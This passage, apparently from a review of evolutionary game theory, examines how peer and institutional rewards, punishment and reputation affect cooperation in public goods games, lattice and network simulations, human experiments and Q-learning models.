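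Players cooperate, but not stably. In the paper's example, both probabilities are 0.1, and all four strategies earn the same when half the players reward and 22 per cent normally give. From some starting points the population moves towards such mixtures, while from others it spends longer and longer in one uniform state after another. Random shocks move it between these two kinds of behaviour, so even the average level of cooperation over time never settles.

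*Replicator dynamics of reward & reputation in public goods games* (Hauert, 2010) extended the analysis to groups of any size and similarly found that rewards can stimulate cooperation but do not stabilise it, that reputation is essential, and that combining the two produces unpredictable oscillations. Larger groups also allow a form of free-riding that is impossible in pairs, because a player can leave the rewarding to someone else, as *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* points out.

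Better information about players who fail to reward can stabilise cooperation in the two-player game. Suppose everyone normally gives. A rewarder receives b and pays the cost of the reward. A non-rewarder saves this cost but loses the gift with probability μ. Rewarding is therefore the better choice if

μ > (cost of rewarding)/b

In the example, the threshold is one third. If players withhold gifts from more than a third of the non-rewarders they meet, and rewarders attract at least a few extra gifts, rewarding always earns more than not rewarding. The population then moves to universal giving and rewarding, provided that nobody can punish. The oscillations that Sigmund and colleagues found therefore arise in a population with poor information. *Incentives and opportunism* (Hilbe and Sigmund, 2010) derives the same threshold in a larger model.

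### Why punishers can replace rewarders

A rewarder pays for every cooperator it meets, whereas a punisher pays for every defector. The table compares their expected spending in groups of five if each act costs 0.2.

| Share of cooperators | Rewarder pays | Punisher pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0 |

Plain cooperators therefore displace rewarders fastest when everyone cooperates, whereas punishers then have no expenses and earn the same as plain cooperators. With a reward fund, each rewarder pays a fixed c′, but the rewarder's disadvantage still grows with cooperation because others take more of the money. In Sasaki and Uchida's example, this disadvantage reaches at most 0.05.

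*The Dynamics of Public Goods* (Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund, 2004) studies a game in which players can fine defectors in their group. With the paper's parameters, punishers keep defectors out if they make up at least 35 per cent of a cooperative population in groups of five, or 19 per cent in groups of ten. But because punishers earn the same as plain cooperators in such a population, nothing holds their share above that level. It drifts by chance until defectors can invade, and then cooperation collapses.

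A little information about players' reputations solves this problem for punishers. If contributors occasionally withhold their contributions when they know that nobody in the group will punish them, non-punishers lose some benefits and punishers gain the advantage. Cooperation with punishment is then stable, but so is defection, so punishment can preserve cooperation but cannot start it in a population of defectors. With the same small amount of information, rewards between players can start cooperation but not preserve it. Sigmund and colleagues judge punishment to be much more effective, which is true if the aim is to maintain existing cooperation.

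Hilbe and Sigmund put both incentives into one model, in which players have a single probability μ of knowing whether a partner rewards, punishes or does neither. Some players are opportunists, who change their behaviour when they have this information. With a benefit of 3 and an incentive that costs 1 to give, the path from defection to cooperation looks like this:

1. Most players defect unless they know that an incentive awaits them. Rewarders attract a few gifts and spread, however small μ is. Punishers could spread at this stage only if μ were above one quarter.
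2. Among rewarders, players who cooperate by default collect every reward, while those who wait for information miss most of them. Cooperating by default spreads.
3. Now that nearly everyone cooperates, rewarders pay 1 for each gift and punishers pay nothing. Punishers replace the rewarders.
4. Non-punishers lose gifts whenever an opportunist recognises them, so punishers keep their advantage.

The population ends up cooperating with hardly any rewards, although it would earn more with them. If rewards are worth 2, two rewarding cooperators earn 3 each when both have given and received a gift, while two punishing cooperators earn only 2 each. Imitation favours the punisher because players compare themselves with others in the same population, where the punisher saves the cost of rewarding and still collects rewards from others.

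Hilbe and Sigmund found the same sequence in finite populations with rare mutations, using a learning rule based on the Moran process. Unless information was very good, opportunists who gave rewards were the only mutants more likely than a neutral mutant to invade a population of opportunistic defectors who used no incentives. The population spent much less time in that state when rewards were allowed.

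### Ways to keep cooperation going

Each of the remedies for second-order free-riding assumes something about information, institutions or the public good itself. Reputation works only if players learn who rewards and act on it often enough that non-rewarders lose more in gifts than they save by not rewarding. That is easier to imagine in a village or an online marketplace than among strangers who meet once.

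A temporary fund needs no reputation, and it works if the public good can sustain cooperation after the fund ends, as in the threshold game when the risk is large enough. In a donation game or an ordinary public goods game, where defectors always have the advantage, a voluntary fund produces cycles.

Punishers can also replace a reward fund. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* adds two strategies to the three above: punishers who fund a common system of fines, and players who stay out of the game. The option to stay out is enough to produce a cycle. Hauert and colleagues explain that defectors do well among cooperators, non-participants do well among defectors, and cooperators do well when most players stay out, because the remaining groups are small and each contributor gets back more of its own contribution. In the newer model, a few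 rewarders enter this cycle, spread through nearly the whole population and then give way to punishers, who remain. Without the rewarders, the cycle continues. Punishers also replace reward funds when everyone has to take part, but in both cases someone must have the power to collect fines.

A simpler change would be to pay only those who paid into the fund. In Sasaki and Uchida's example, a rewarder would then always pay 0.2 and receive 0.25, while a plain cooperator would pay 0.1 and receive nothing. Rewarders would earn more than plain cooperators or defectors at every level of cooperation. Whoever runs the fund would have to know who paid into it as well as who contributed to the public good, and would still have to turn 0.1 into 0.25. They would also have to turn away defectors, who could otherwise pay 0.1 into the fund and receive 0.25 without contributing to the public good.

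An equal compulsory levy prevents free-riding on the fund, and the money can go to an institution that switches from rewards to fines, as in the policy of Chen and colleagues. But the levy only works if an authority can make defectors pay too, and the players have to set up that authority first. Rewarders may also gain some protection without an authority if players interact and imitate locally, since rewards then go mostly to neighbours.

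## Rewards when players copy only their neighbours

In most of the models so far, any player can meet and copy any other. Many studies instead give each player a fixed position on a lattice, where players meet and copy only those nearby. Cooperators can then form clusters and mostly benefit one another. These clusters can sustain cooperation without any reward, and they also change the effect of rewards.

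### How a lattice simulation works

Attila Szolnoki and Matjaž Perc describe a typical procedure in *Reward and cooperation in the spatial public goods game*:

1. Players occupy the points of a square grid whose opposite edges join up, so everyone has four nearest neighbours. Each player starts with a random strategy.
2. Every player belongs to five groups of five. One consists of the player and its four neighbours, and each of the other four has one of those neighbours at its centre. Because the groups overlap, a player shares games with 12 others, although it can copy only four of them.
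3. The computer draws a player and one of its neighbours at random and adds up what each earns in its five groups.
4. The neighbour copies the player with the Fermi probability, using a noise of K = 0.5. The computer then draws another pair.

A Monte Carlo step consists of as many draws as there are players. Szolnoki and Perc ran up to ten million steps on grids between 400 and 5,000 players wide, and recorded the share of each strategy once the population had settled. A large grid often settles into a lasting mixture of strategies, so these shares replace the fixation probabilities and long-run frequencies used in the earlier models. The grid has to be large because, without mutations, a strategy that dies out by chance never returns.

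Players compare their total payoffs from five games, so K = 0.5 corresponds to β = 2 for total payoffs, or β = 10 for the average payoff per game. This is fairly strong selection.

### How clusters protect cooperators

Suppose c = 1 and r = 3.5, and a straight border separates a region of cooperators from a region of defectors. A cooperator on the border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 7.6 in total. The defector opposite has one cooperating neighbour and earns 4.9. Cooperators along a straight border earn more than the defectors opposite whenever r is above 2.27, whereas in a large mixed population cooperators earn more only if r is above 5.

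However, borders do not stay straight. A lone defector inside a cluster earns 14, while each cooperator next to it earns 11.1, so these neighbours tend to copy it, leaving each defector with fewer cooperators to exploit. Simulations are needed to find the balance between these effects. Without rewards, cooperators survive on the square lattice if r is above 3.74 and eliminate the defectors if r is above 5.49. The lattice thus lets cooperators survive at a lower r than in a large mixed population, but when r is between 5 and 5.49 it also protects some defectors, who would disappear from such a population.

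Szabó and Tőke report that when cooperators are rare in the prisoner's dilemma, they live in scattered colonies that wander across the grid, merge, split and sometimes vanish. Defectors, when they are rare, survive in small groups that also wander. A lone defector has the highest payoff on the grid, so a neighbour soon copies it. The original defector then earns less because it has one fewer cooperator to exploit.

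In their model, two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns b from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0. Each player also played against itself, which gave every cooperator an extra 1 and every defector nothing. Cooperators survived up to b = 1.85 at noise level K = 0.1 and up to b = 1.66 at K = 0.5. Szolnoki, Vukov and Szabó (2009), in *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas*, studied the same payoffs on the same kind of lattice without self-play. They found that cooperators could not survive above b = 1.08 at any noise level, so cooperators survived at higher b in the original model mostly because of self-play.

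### What noise and the update rule change

The best noise level K for cooperators depends on whether the game is played in pairs or in groups. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009) compared pairs with groups of five in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*. Cooperators survived at the lowest r when K was intermediate for pairs on the square lattice, but when K approached zero for groups of five.

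Szolnoki and colleagues attribute the difference to triangles of mutual neighbours. On a square lattice, no two neighbours of a player are neighbours of each other, but group games connect them indirectly because they all play in the same game. On a triangular lattice, where many of a player's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, a K near zero was best for games between pairs too.

Guan, Wu and Wang (2007), in *Effects of inhomogeneous activity of players and noise on cooperation*, found that more noise could raise cooperation, lower it, or do first one and then the other, depending on r and on whether players updated one at a time or all together. In the study without self-play, players could also copy one another's K. As long as both strategies survived, a single K eventually took over, and it was close to the one that produced the most cooperation.

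Under very weak selection, the lattice does not help cooperation spread among players who imitate by the Fermi rule. Wang and Szolnoki (2023), in *Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection*, calculated the r above which a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than under neutral drift. For groups of five in a large population, this threshold is 5 under the Fermi rule, the same as in a mixed population. It is 3.57 if a random player dies and its neighbours compete to fill the place, and 3.95 if a player chooses among its own strategy and those of all its neighbours in proportion to their fitness.

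The derivation also works with a per-head reward. If the reward adds aθ to a cooperator's payoff in each game, cooperation has the advantage when aθ > g, where g is the payoff gap for a mixed population. The threshold is therefore the same whether or not the players are on a lattice. A lattice can reduce the necessary reward only if selection is strong enough for clusters to matter.

Even under strong selection, a lattice does not help cooperators in every game. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, simulated 10,000 players in 1,681 two-player games, 100 times each. Under most update rules, the lattice made hardly any difference in the prisoner's dilemma. It increased cooperation in stag hunts and reduced it in snowdrift games, especially when each player had six or eight neighbours. Cooperation increased substantially in the prisoner's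 dilemma only when players always copied their most successful neighbour. Under the Fermi rule, the effects were clear at β = 10 and weakened at β = 1 and β = 0.1.

Roca and colleagues attribute the opposite effects to cooperators having more cooperating neighbours than they would in a mixed population. In a stag hunt, some neighbourhoods pass the threshold even when the population as a whole is below it, and cooperation spreads from there. In a snowdrift game, cooperators stop spreading once their own neighbourhoods reach the balance point, which leaves the rest of the lattice below it.

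The effect of a per-head reward on a lattice therefore depends on which game it creates. In the earlier examples, a reward of 1.5 turned one prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt and another into a snowdrift game. Local interaction should make the reward more effective in the stag hunt and less effective in the snowdrift game.

### Rewarders on a lattice

Szolnoki and Perc let defectors, plain cooperators and rewarders compete on the lattice. A cooperator receives the full reward in a group with four other rewarders, and a quarter of it for each rewarder if there are fewer. A rewarder pays the full cost if all four other members cooperate, and a quarter of it for each cooperator if fewer do. (The original paper calls the full reward β, which here means selection intensity.)

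With r = 2, cooperation would die out without rewards. The table shows which strategies survive when the full cost is 0.01.

| Full reward | Surviving strategies |
|---|---|
| Very small | Defectors |
| Slightly larger | Defectors and rewarders |
| Moderate, up to 0.775 | Rewarders |
| 0.775 to 0.873 | All three |
| Above 0.873 | Rewarders and plain cooperators |

Moderate rewards eliminate the defectors, but a larger reward can bring them back because of what happens at the boundaries between clusters. The next table gives total payoffs, calculated from the model's formulas, for r = 2, a full reward of 0.9 and a full cost of 0.05. Szolnoki and Perc used these values for a series of pictures in which all three strategies persist.

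| Where two strategies meet | Payoffs | Strategy with the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Straight border between rewarders and defectors | Rewarder 4.96, defector 2.80 | Rewarders |
| Straight border between defectors and plain cooperators | Defector 2.80, plain cooperator 2.20 | Defectors |
| Straight border between rewarders and plain cooperators | Rewarder 7.68, plain cooperator 6.58 | Rewarders |
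| One plain cooperator surrounded by rewarders | Plain cooperator 9.50, neighbouring rewarder 8.80 | Plain cooperators |

Rewarders in a solid block give most of their rewards to each other, so they have the advantage along a straight border with plain cooperators. But a plain cooperator inside the block receives rewards from all its neighbours and gives none. Plain cooperators therefore spread among the rewarders but, unlike in a mixed population, do not replace them all.

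Once plain cooperators have formed regions of their own, defectors invade those regions, and rewarders then invade the defectors. The same cycle occurs in a mixed population, but here its stages happen at the same time in different places. Each strategy is always spreading in some areas and shrinking in others, so the overall shares can stay constant.

A more productive public good can make this cycle more favourable to defectors. At r = 3.5, cooperation still dies out without rewards, and smaller rewards are enough to sustain it. But when the full cost is 0.05, defectors make up as much as 19 per cent of the population in the range where all three strategies survive, more than in the example with r = 2. The higher r helps plain cooperators survive, which gives defectors more players to exploit. Szolnoki and Perc compare this to feeding prey, which increases the number of predators.

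At r = 4.4, cooperators survive without rewards, and larger rewards steadily reduce the number of defectors. With a full cost of 0.01, defectors disappear only if the full reward is above 0.58. When rewards are very small, plain cooperators and rewarders form separate clusters, and the type that does better against defectors gradually takes over the other's territory. With a full cost of 0.001, raising the full reward from 0.003 to 0.004 changes the surviving type from plain cooperators to rewarders.

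Rewards make the greatest difference when the public good is too unproductive to sustain cooperation by itself. Moderate rewards can do better than high ones, though sometimes only over a narrow range. In the example with r = 2 and a cost of 0.01, defectors survive when the reward is between 0.775 and 0.873, but even larger rewards eliminate them again. With a higher cost, defectors can persist over a much wider range of rewards.

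*Offer of a reward does not always promote trust in spatial games* (2026) examines rewards in a different game on a lattice, in which half the players decide whether to trust a neighbour with an investment and the other half decide whether to return part of the proceeds. Trust emerged mainly when the returns made investing worthwhile and the rewards covered the cost of returning the money.

### Rewards that respond to defectors

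Rewarders bear the cost of rewarding even when no defectors are nearby, which gives plain cooperators their advantage. *Evolutionary advantages of adaptive rewarding* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2012) lets rewarders adjust the size of their rewards. Each rewarder has an activity level that starts at zero. Whenever a player switches to defection, every rewarder who shares a group with that player raises its activity by one. Every second round, all rewarders with activity above zero lower it by one. The reward and its cost are both proportional to the activity level.

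Szolnoki and Perc compared this adaptive rule with steady rewarding at r = 2, with a cost equal to 10 per cent of the reward. Under steady rewarding, defectors survived at almost every reward size. Under the adaptive rule, much smaller rewards were enough to reduce their numbers. As the reward increment grew, rewarders gradually took over the whole lattice, and plain cooperators never became established.

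The rule breaks the cycle because rewarders stop giving rewards once defectors stop advancing. Plain cooperators then earn no more than rewarders, so they cannot spread behind the front and leave the population open to another invasion. After the defectors have gone, the two types are equivalent and their shares change only by chance. Rewarders are usually the majority by then, so they are more likely to take over. Rare mutations increase their advantage, because the two types are no longer equivalent when a new defector appears.

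At r = 4.4, all three strategies can coexist under the adaptive rule, but not in a cycle. Plain cooperators and defectors form a stable mixture that competes as a unit against the rewarders. At r = 3.5, plain cooperators are too weak to form such a mixture and survive only in small patches where defectors and rewarders meet.

Adaptive fines still did better than adaptive rewards. When the cost was 40 per cent of the incentive, fines eliminated defectors at smaller values than rewards did. In a direct comparison at r = 2, rewarders advanced into the defectors' territory faster than punishers did but left a ragged border where defectors could survive. Punishers kept a compact front and eventually eliminated the defectors. Szolnoki and Perc conclude that rewards make cooperators advance too aggressively and so lose some of the protection of a solid cluster.

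### When defectors reward one another

Defectors could also set up a reward fund for themselves. Szolnoki and Perc (2015), in *Antisocial pool rewarding does not deter public cooperation*, gave cooperators and defectors identical funds. In each group, members contribute 1 to their own side's fund, which multiplies the total by r′, and they share the result. A sole contributor gets back only the 1 it contributed. Only contributors receive anything, so nobody can free-ride on the rewards.

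Players who join a fund earn more than those who don't, so the contest in a mixed population is between rewarding cooperators and rewarding defectors. If each starts with half the population and r is below 5, the defectors always win, however large r′ is. With equal numbers, the two funds have equal value and cancel out, so the defectors keep their usual advantage from the public goods game.

Cooperators can win when they are a large majority, because they nearly always have someone to share a fund with, while the few defectors are often alone. According to the payoff formulas, the threshold is about 74 per cent cooperators when r = 3.5 and r′ = 2. Identical rewards for both sides therefore make full cooperation stable but cannot produce it when the two sides start in equal numbers.

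On a lattice, such majorities form locally on their own. At r = 3.5, raising r′ for both sides was enough to change the final population from one made up entirely of rewarding defectors to one made up entirely of rewarding cooperators. The final state did not depend on how many of each type there were at the start.

Two calculations for r = 3.8 show why equal rewards favour one side. Along a straight border, a cooperator earns 3.4 more than the defector opposite. The funds do not change this, because each of the two has partners from its own side in four of its five groups. A lone defector inside a cluster of cooperators is in a different position:

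| Fund multiplier r′ | Lone defector | Neighbouring cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no benefit from the fund) | 15.2 | 12.5 |
| 1.3 | 15.2 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 15.2 | 17.5 |

A lone defector can exploit cooperators but has nobody to share its fund with. Defectors that gather to use their fund have few cooperators to exploit. Cooperators do not face this choice, because gathering raises their income from both the public good and the fund. In simulations at r = 3.8, without the funds, cooperators survived only in small clusters, while at r′ = 1.3 they survived in larger ones. At r′ = 2, defectors could no longer break through the border with cooperators, and cooperators took over the lattice.

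Szolnoki and Perc then replaced some of the links between neighbours with random ones, which lets defectors belong to the same fund while exploiting cooperators elsewhere. With r′ = 2, cooperators needed a higher r to survive as the share of random links rose. The required r stayed below 3.74, the value needed without funds, until about half the links were random, and it stayed below 5 even when all the links were random. These results do not cover plain cooperators who collect rewards without paying, because the funds exclude them.

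### Which players an institution should subsidise

In the previous models, either peers or an institution gives the rewards. Nguyen and colleagues combine the two in an August 2026 study. Defectors, plain cooperators, rewarders and punishers play a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and an institution can add 1 to the payoffs of some of these types or fine them 1.

Nguyen and colleagues placed 10,000 players on a square lattice, starting with equal numbers of each type, and set the noise to K = 0.3. They ran the simulations for 100,000 steps, varying both the cost of a peer incentive and its effect on the recipient between 0 and 3, and found that defectors survived under every policy.

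When the institution could only give rewards, the choice of recipients made a large difference:

- Rewarding plain cooperators alone produced no more cooperation than having no institution.
- Rewarding punishers led to more cooperation than rewarding rewarders.
- Rewarding both punishers and rewarders led to the most cooperation.
- Adding plain cooperators to the recipients brought no further gain and sometimes reduced cooperation.

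The subsidy gave plain cooperators an advantage over rewarders and punishers, but it was also small. In this game, a reward must exceed 2 to make cooperating the better choice against every partner. The simulations therefore show that a small subsidy for plain cooperators is ineffective, but they don't show that a larger one would be.

Fines worked best when the institution targeted only defectors. Fining punishers, or punishers and rewarders together, nearly wiped out cooperation. When the institution fined defectors and rewarders, clusters of punishers survived. Fining defectors and punishers instead left clusters of rewarders and about half as much cooperation.

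Nguyen and colleagues report two results that cannot both be right. They find that paying plain cooperators 1 does no better than having no institution, but that every policy with defectors among its targets, including fining the other three types 1, does clearly better. Fermi imitators respond only to payoff differences, so this payment and this fine have the same effect on imitation. Nguyen and colleagues are also inconsistent about subsidies for punishers alone, which they place near the top in their cooperation results but later call particularly ineffective.

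The institution's choice mattered only if the peer incentives were strong. When a peer incentive cost 0.6 and changed the recipient's payoff by 0.4 or 1, cooperation declined towards zero under every policy. When it changed the payoff by 3, some cooperation remained, but even the best system of fines preserved less than a third of the initial level, so fewer than a quarter of the players cooperated at the end. Cooperation fell throughout these runs, so the final figures may overstate what the fines can sustain.

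### Why the most cooperative policy is not the best for welfare

Subsidies for punishers did more for cooperation, while subsidies for rewarders were better for social welfare. The payoffs explain this difference, as in the earlier example where a peer incentive costs 0.6 and changes the recipient's payoff by 3.

| Pair of players | Combined payoff |
|---|---|
| Two defectors | 2.0 |
| Plain cooperator and defector | 5.0 |
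| Punisher and defector | 1.4 |
| Two plain cooperators | 6.0 |
| Two rewarders | 10.8 |

When a punisher meets a defector, the punisher gives up 0.6 and the defector loses 3, so their combined payoff falls by 3.6. The pair ends up with less than two defectors would have earned. A rewarder who meets a cooperator adds 2.4 to their combined payoff. Because defectors never disappear in these simulations, punishers keep reducing the total payoff, and a policy that supports punishers can increase cooperation while lowering welfare.

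Nguyen and colleagues found that once the institution was subsidising rewarders, subsidising punishers as well barely raised welfare further. Raising the cost of peer incentives from 0 to 1 reduced welfare substantially, by about as much as increasing the effect of each incentive from 2 to 3 raised it.

The advantage of rewarders depends on the assumption that a reward raises the recipient's payoff by more than it lowers the rewarder's. If a reward lowered the rewarder's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by only 0.8, each reward would lower welfare, as punishment does, though by much less.

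A similar conflict arises when institutions, rather than peers, provide the incentives. For mixed and structured populations, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared institutions that rewarded cooperators based on the level of cooperation in either the whole population or each neighbourhood. The spending per player that maximised welfare differed considerably from the spending that minimised cost or maximised cooperation.

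### Networks in which some players have many more links

Wang, Chen and colleagues looked for the cheapest way to reach a target level of cooperation on networks where every player has the same number of neighbours, such as lattices (*Optimization of institutional incentives for cooperation in structured populations*, 2023). In their prisoner's dilemma, the best reward and the best fine were the same size, and neither changed over time. An institution on such a network can therefore use one fixed rate for every player.

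Links in real social networks are usually spread unevenly, so researchers often represent these networks by scale-free networks, in which most players have few links and a few hubs have very many. A hub plays more games than other players, so its total payoff can be much larger, and many players can copy it.

Suppose players add up their payoffs from a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. A defecting hub with 20 cooperating neighbours earns 40. One of those neighbours has two links, to the hub and to another cooperator, and earns 2 − 2 = 0. If an institution gives this neighbour a reward of 5, its payoff is still 35 below the hub's, and it will almost certainly copy the hub if it compares their payoffs. A reward that would be generous on a lattice has little effect here, and the neighbour adds to the hub's income for as long as it cooperates.

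An institution with a limited budget may therefore do better by paying hubs more. *Optimal distribution of incentives for public cooperation in heterogeneous interaction environments* (2014) tested how an institution should divide its incentives among players with different numbers of links, using a public goods game on a scale-free network. When r was large, it was best to give well-connected cooperators larger rewards than poorly connected ones. This may not hold for less productive public goods.

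Spending more can even reduce cooperation. Cimpeanu, Santos and Han (2023), in *Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation?*, simulated an outside institution that invests in cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma on uneven networks. When players copied one another with some randomness, careless support for cooperators often led to their decline. Cooperation rose and fell in cycles, which lowered its overall level and used up the institution's budget.

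One possible reason is that rewards can keep cooperators alive next to well-connected defectors, who then have more players to exploit. Plain cooperators sustained defectors on the lattice in a similar way, although the rewards there came from other players. But in a mixed population, a larger per-head reward never lowers the long-run cooperation frequency. On an uneven network, an institution needs to know who is connected to whom before it can assume that a larger budget will produce more cooperation.

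## What experiments with people show

The models assume that people switch strategy as the Fermi rule describes and that a reward simply adds to the payoff from cooperating. Experimenters have mostly examined these assumptions separately. The studies that most closely measured how people switch strategy offered no rewards beyond the game's own payoffs.

### How students switched

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) fitted the Fermi rule to the choices of 400 biology students at three German universities. The students played in 25 groups of 16, on a four-by-four grid whose opposite edges were joined. In each of 25 rounds, a student made a single choice to cooperate or defect, which applied to all four neighbours. Each game paid T = 0.40, R = 0.30, P = 0.10 or S = 0 euros, which is a donation game with b = 0.30 and c = 0.10, with 0.10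 added to every payoff. A student therefore earned 0.40 euros more per round by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the neighbours chose. After each round, students saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned. Fifteen groups kept the same neighbours throughout, and in the other ten the computer reshuffled everyone after each round.

Nobody can observe which neighbour a student has in mind, so Traulsen and colleagues compared each student with the highest earner among the neighbours who had made the opposite choice. The best fit was β = 1.20 ± 0.25 per euro, or about 0.48 if payoffs are averaged over games and measured in units of c, as in the earlier examples with c = 1. Selection was therefore too strong for weak-selection results to be reliable, though students were still far from always copying the better earner.

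Cooperators and defectors also behaved differently. The table gives the chance of switching under the single curve and under separate curves for the two groups.

| Best neighbour who chose the opposite earned | Single curve | Cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 euros less | 35% | 44% | 22% |
| The same | 50% | 53% | 31% |
| 0.50 euros more | 65% | 61% | 43% |
| 1.00 euro more | 77% | 69% | 55% |

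Defectors were more reluctant to change at every payoff difference in the table. The Fermi rule has no room for this, because it gives both groups the same curve. (The paper also prints formulas that add random switching to the separate curves without refitting them. This counts it twice, since the observed choices already include it.)

Many switches did not involve copying. A defector surrounded by four defectors cooperated in the next round 25 per cent of the time, and a cooperator surrounded by four cooperators defected 28 per cent of the time, although the second figure comes from only 45 cases. Some of these switches may have been deliberate, since a cooperator among cooperators can earn the most by defecting.

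At the start, 38 per cent of choices did not match those of the most successful player nearby, and this share fell by about 4 per cent of its value each round. A random choice between two actions matches by luck half the time, so Traulsen and colleagues simulated players who at first chose at random 76 per cent of the time, a share that would fall to 30 per cent by round 25. These simulations reproduced the decline in cooperation in the fixed-neighbour groups that they used for the fit, where cooperation began at about 70 per cent and averaged 27 per cent over the rounds.

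Behaviour was still changing when the game ended, so the experiment shows how people switch strategies but not what behaviour they would settle into. The experiment also casts doubt on the formula for the long-run cooperation frequency, which assumes that mutations are rare. With 16 players, the formula requires a mutation rate well below about 2 per cent, but the students switched spontaneously at more than ten times that rate.

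### Copying success or answering cooperation

The level of cooperation did not differ significantly between students with fixed neighbours on a grid and those with changing neighbours. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the same data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* to find out why. They fitted three rules: copying the best neighbour with some random choices, the Fermi rule with some random choices, and a rule that ignores payoffs. In simulations, none of the three produced more cooperation on a grid, even in much larger populations, because random switching kept breaking up the clusters that cooperators need.

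The reanalysis also showed that experimenters can easily mistake defection for imitation. Defection was almost always the most successful choice in a neighbourhood, so anyone who defected appeared to be copying their most successful neighbour. To correct for this, Grujić and colleagues randomly reassigned the neighbourhoods 10,000 times. Students matched their most successful neighbour only slightly more often in the real neighbourhoods than in the random ones, though the difference was statistically significant.

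Moody conditional cooperation is a rule that does not depend on payoffs, so a reward would have no direct effect on someone who followed it strictly. The rule comes from an earlier experiment by Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*. People who have just cooperated are more likely to cooperate again if many neighbours cooperated. In the 400-student data, people who had just defected became less likely to cooperate as the number of cooperating neighbours rose.

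In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) separated the two explanations by hiding neighbours' earnings from some players. They had 144 people, mostly students in Brussels, play 50 rounds on the same kind of grid, with T = 6, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. Eighty saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, and the other 64 saw only the choices. If people ignore their neighbours' earnings, the two groups should behave alike.

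Cooperation fell from about 50 to about 30 per cent within ten rounds, whether or not people could see their neighbours' earnings. But in the fitted regression, each extra point by which neighbours were ahead raised the log-odds of switching by 0.026 when earnings were hidden and by 0.064 when they were visible. People could not compare hidden earnings, so the 0.026 probably reflects the neighbours' choices, which people could see and which affect earnings. Only the increase from 0.026 to 0.064 is evidence that people compare earnings.

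That evidence supports the Fermi rule's link between payoff differences and switching, but not the whole formula. At equal payoffs, people switched about 29 per cent of the time, whereas the rule predicts half. The very small p-values also overstate the certainty of the result, because the analysis treats every decision as a separate observation, although players in a session influenced one another and there were only nine sessions. Grujić and Lenaerts add that seeing a more successful neighbour may provoke an emotional reaction rather than deliberate imitation. An earlier experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel found no difference between showing each neighbour's payoff and showing only averages, but its participants could compare payoffs in both cases.

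### What random switching does to a reward

A new calculation gives a rough idea of how much these findings matter. In it, players in a large mixed population choose at random half the time, which matches the spontaneous switching rate of about 25 per cent, and otherwise follow the Fermi rule with β = 0.48 and c = 1.

| Reward per cooperator | Share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44% |
| 1 | 50% |
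| 2 | 56% |
| 5 | 67% |
| Unlimited | 71% |

With very rare mutations, a reward of 2 would produce almost full cooperation in a population of 100. At the rate of random choice considered here, it adds only 12 percentage points, and no reward can raise cooperation above 71 per cent. If random choices fell to the 30 per cent estimated for round 25, that maximum would rise to 83 per cent. Both rates of random choice are far above 10 per cent, the rate at which rewards gave the highest average payoff at every fee in the earlier model of decision errors.

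The calculation also overestimates cooperation without a reward because it leaves out the defectors' reluctance to switch. Cooperation among the students averaged 27 per cent. According to the separate curves, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to switch only when cooperators earn 0.54 euros more than defectors, so a reward that only cancelled the payoff gap would leave defectors in the majority. The 0.54 euro figure is uncertain, because cooperators rarely earned more than defectors in the experiment and nobody was paid a reward for cooperating. Still, it suggests that the 50 per cent threshold in the models, aθ = g, is too low for people like these students.

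### Learning from one's own payoffs

Imitators need to know what others did and earned, which *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes as unrealistic in many situations. A player that learns by trial and error needs to know only its own payoffs and whatever it can observe of its surroundings. In Q-learning, a common model of this, the player keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest value but occasionally picks one at random. After each round, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the sum of the payoff it received and a discounted value for the next situation.

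This changes the effect of a reward in two ways. Learners can discover a reward by trying cooperation themselves, so they do not need a cooperator to copy. They also need a reward of a different size, because they compare their own payoffs from two actions. If the same five people always play the earlier public goods game with r = 2 and c = 1, a defector earns 1 more than a cooperator, but a player gains only 0.6 by switching to defection. A reward of 0.8 would therefore be too small for imitators but large enough for learners, provided they care only about the present round and the others behave steadily.

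Learners who take the future into account can cooperate even without a reward. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) placed 2,500 simulated learners on a lattice, where they played a donation game with b = 1.1 and c = 0.1 for two million rounds. Each learner received the number of its neighbours that had cooperated. Learners were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours did, much like conditional cooperators in experiments. Cooperation was highest with three neighbours. With only one, learners defected except when experimenting, and with twelve they never settled on a policy.

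Ku and colleagues found that on scale-free networks, players with few links cooperated fairly often, while well-connected hubs hardly cooperated. In imitation models, hubs are usually the most reliable cooperators. An institution that pays hubs more because it expects others to copy them may therefore waste its money if people learn from their own experience. Ku and colleagues' model contains no rewards, so this inference from who cooperates is untested.

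Real populations probably contain several kinds of learner. In *The complementary roles of conformity and Q-learning in the prisoner's dilemma*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) modelled a mixture of Q-learners and conformists, who follow the majority of their neighbours. Some cooperators in the model pay to fine defectors. The conformists use the Fermi formula with the number of neighbours in place of payoffs, so incentives affect them only by changing what their neighbours do. Cooperation peaked when about 40 per cent of players were conformists and was lowest at about 80 per cent. Conformists held clusters of cooperators together, while Q-learners reacted to the fines and expanded the clusters. It is unknown whether rewards would work best with the same mixture.

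### A tax that players hand out as rewards

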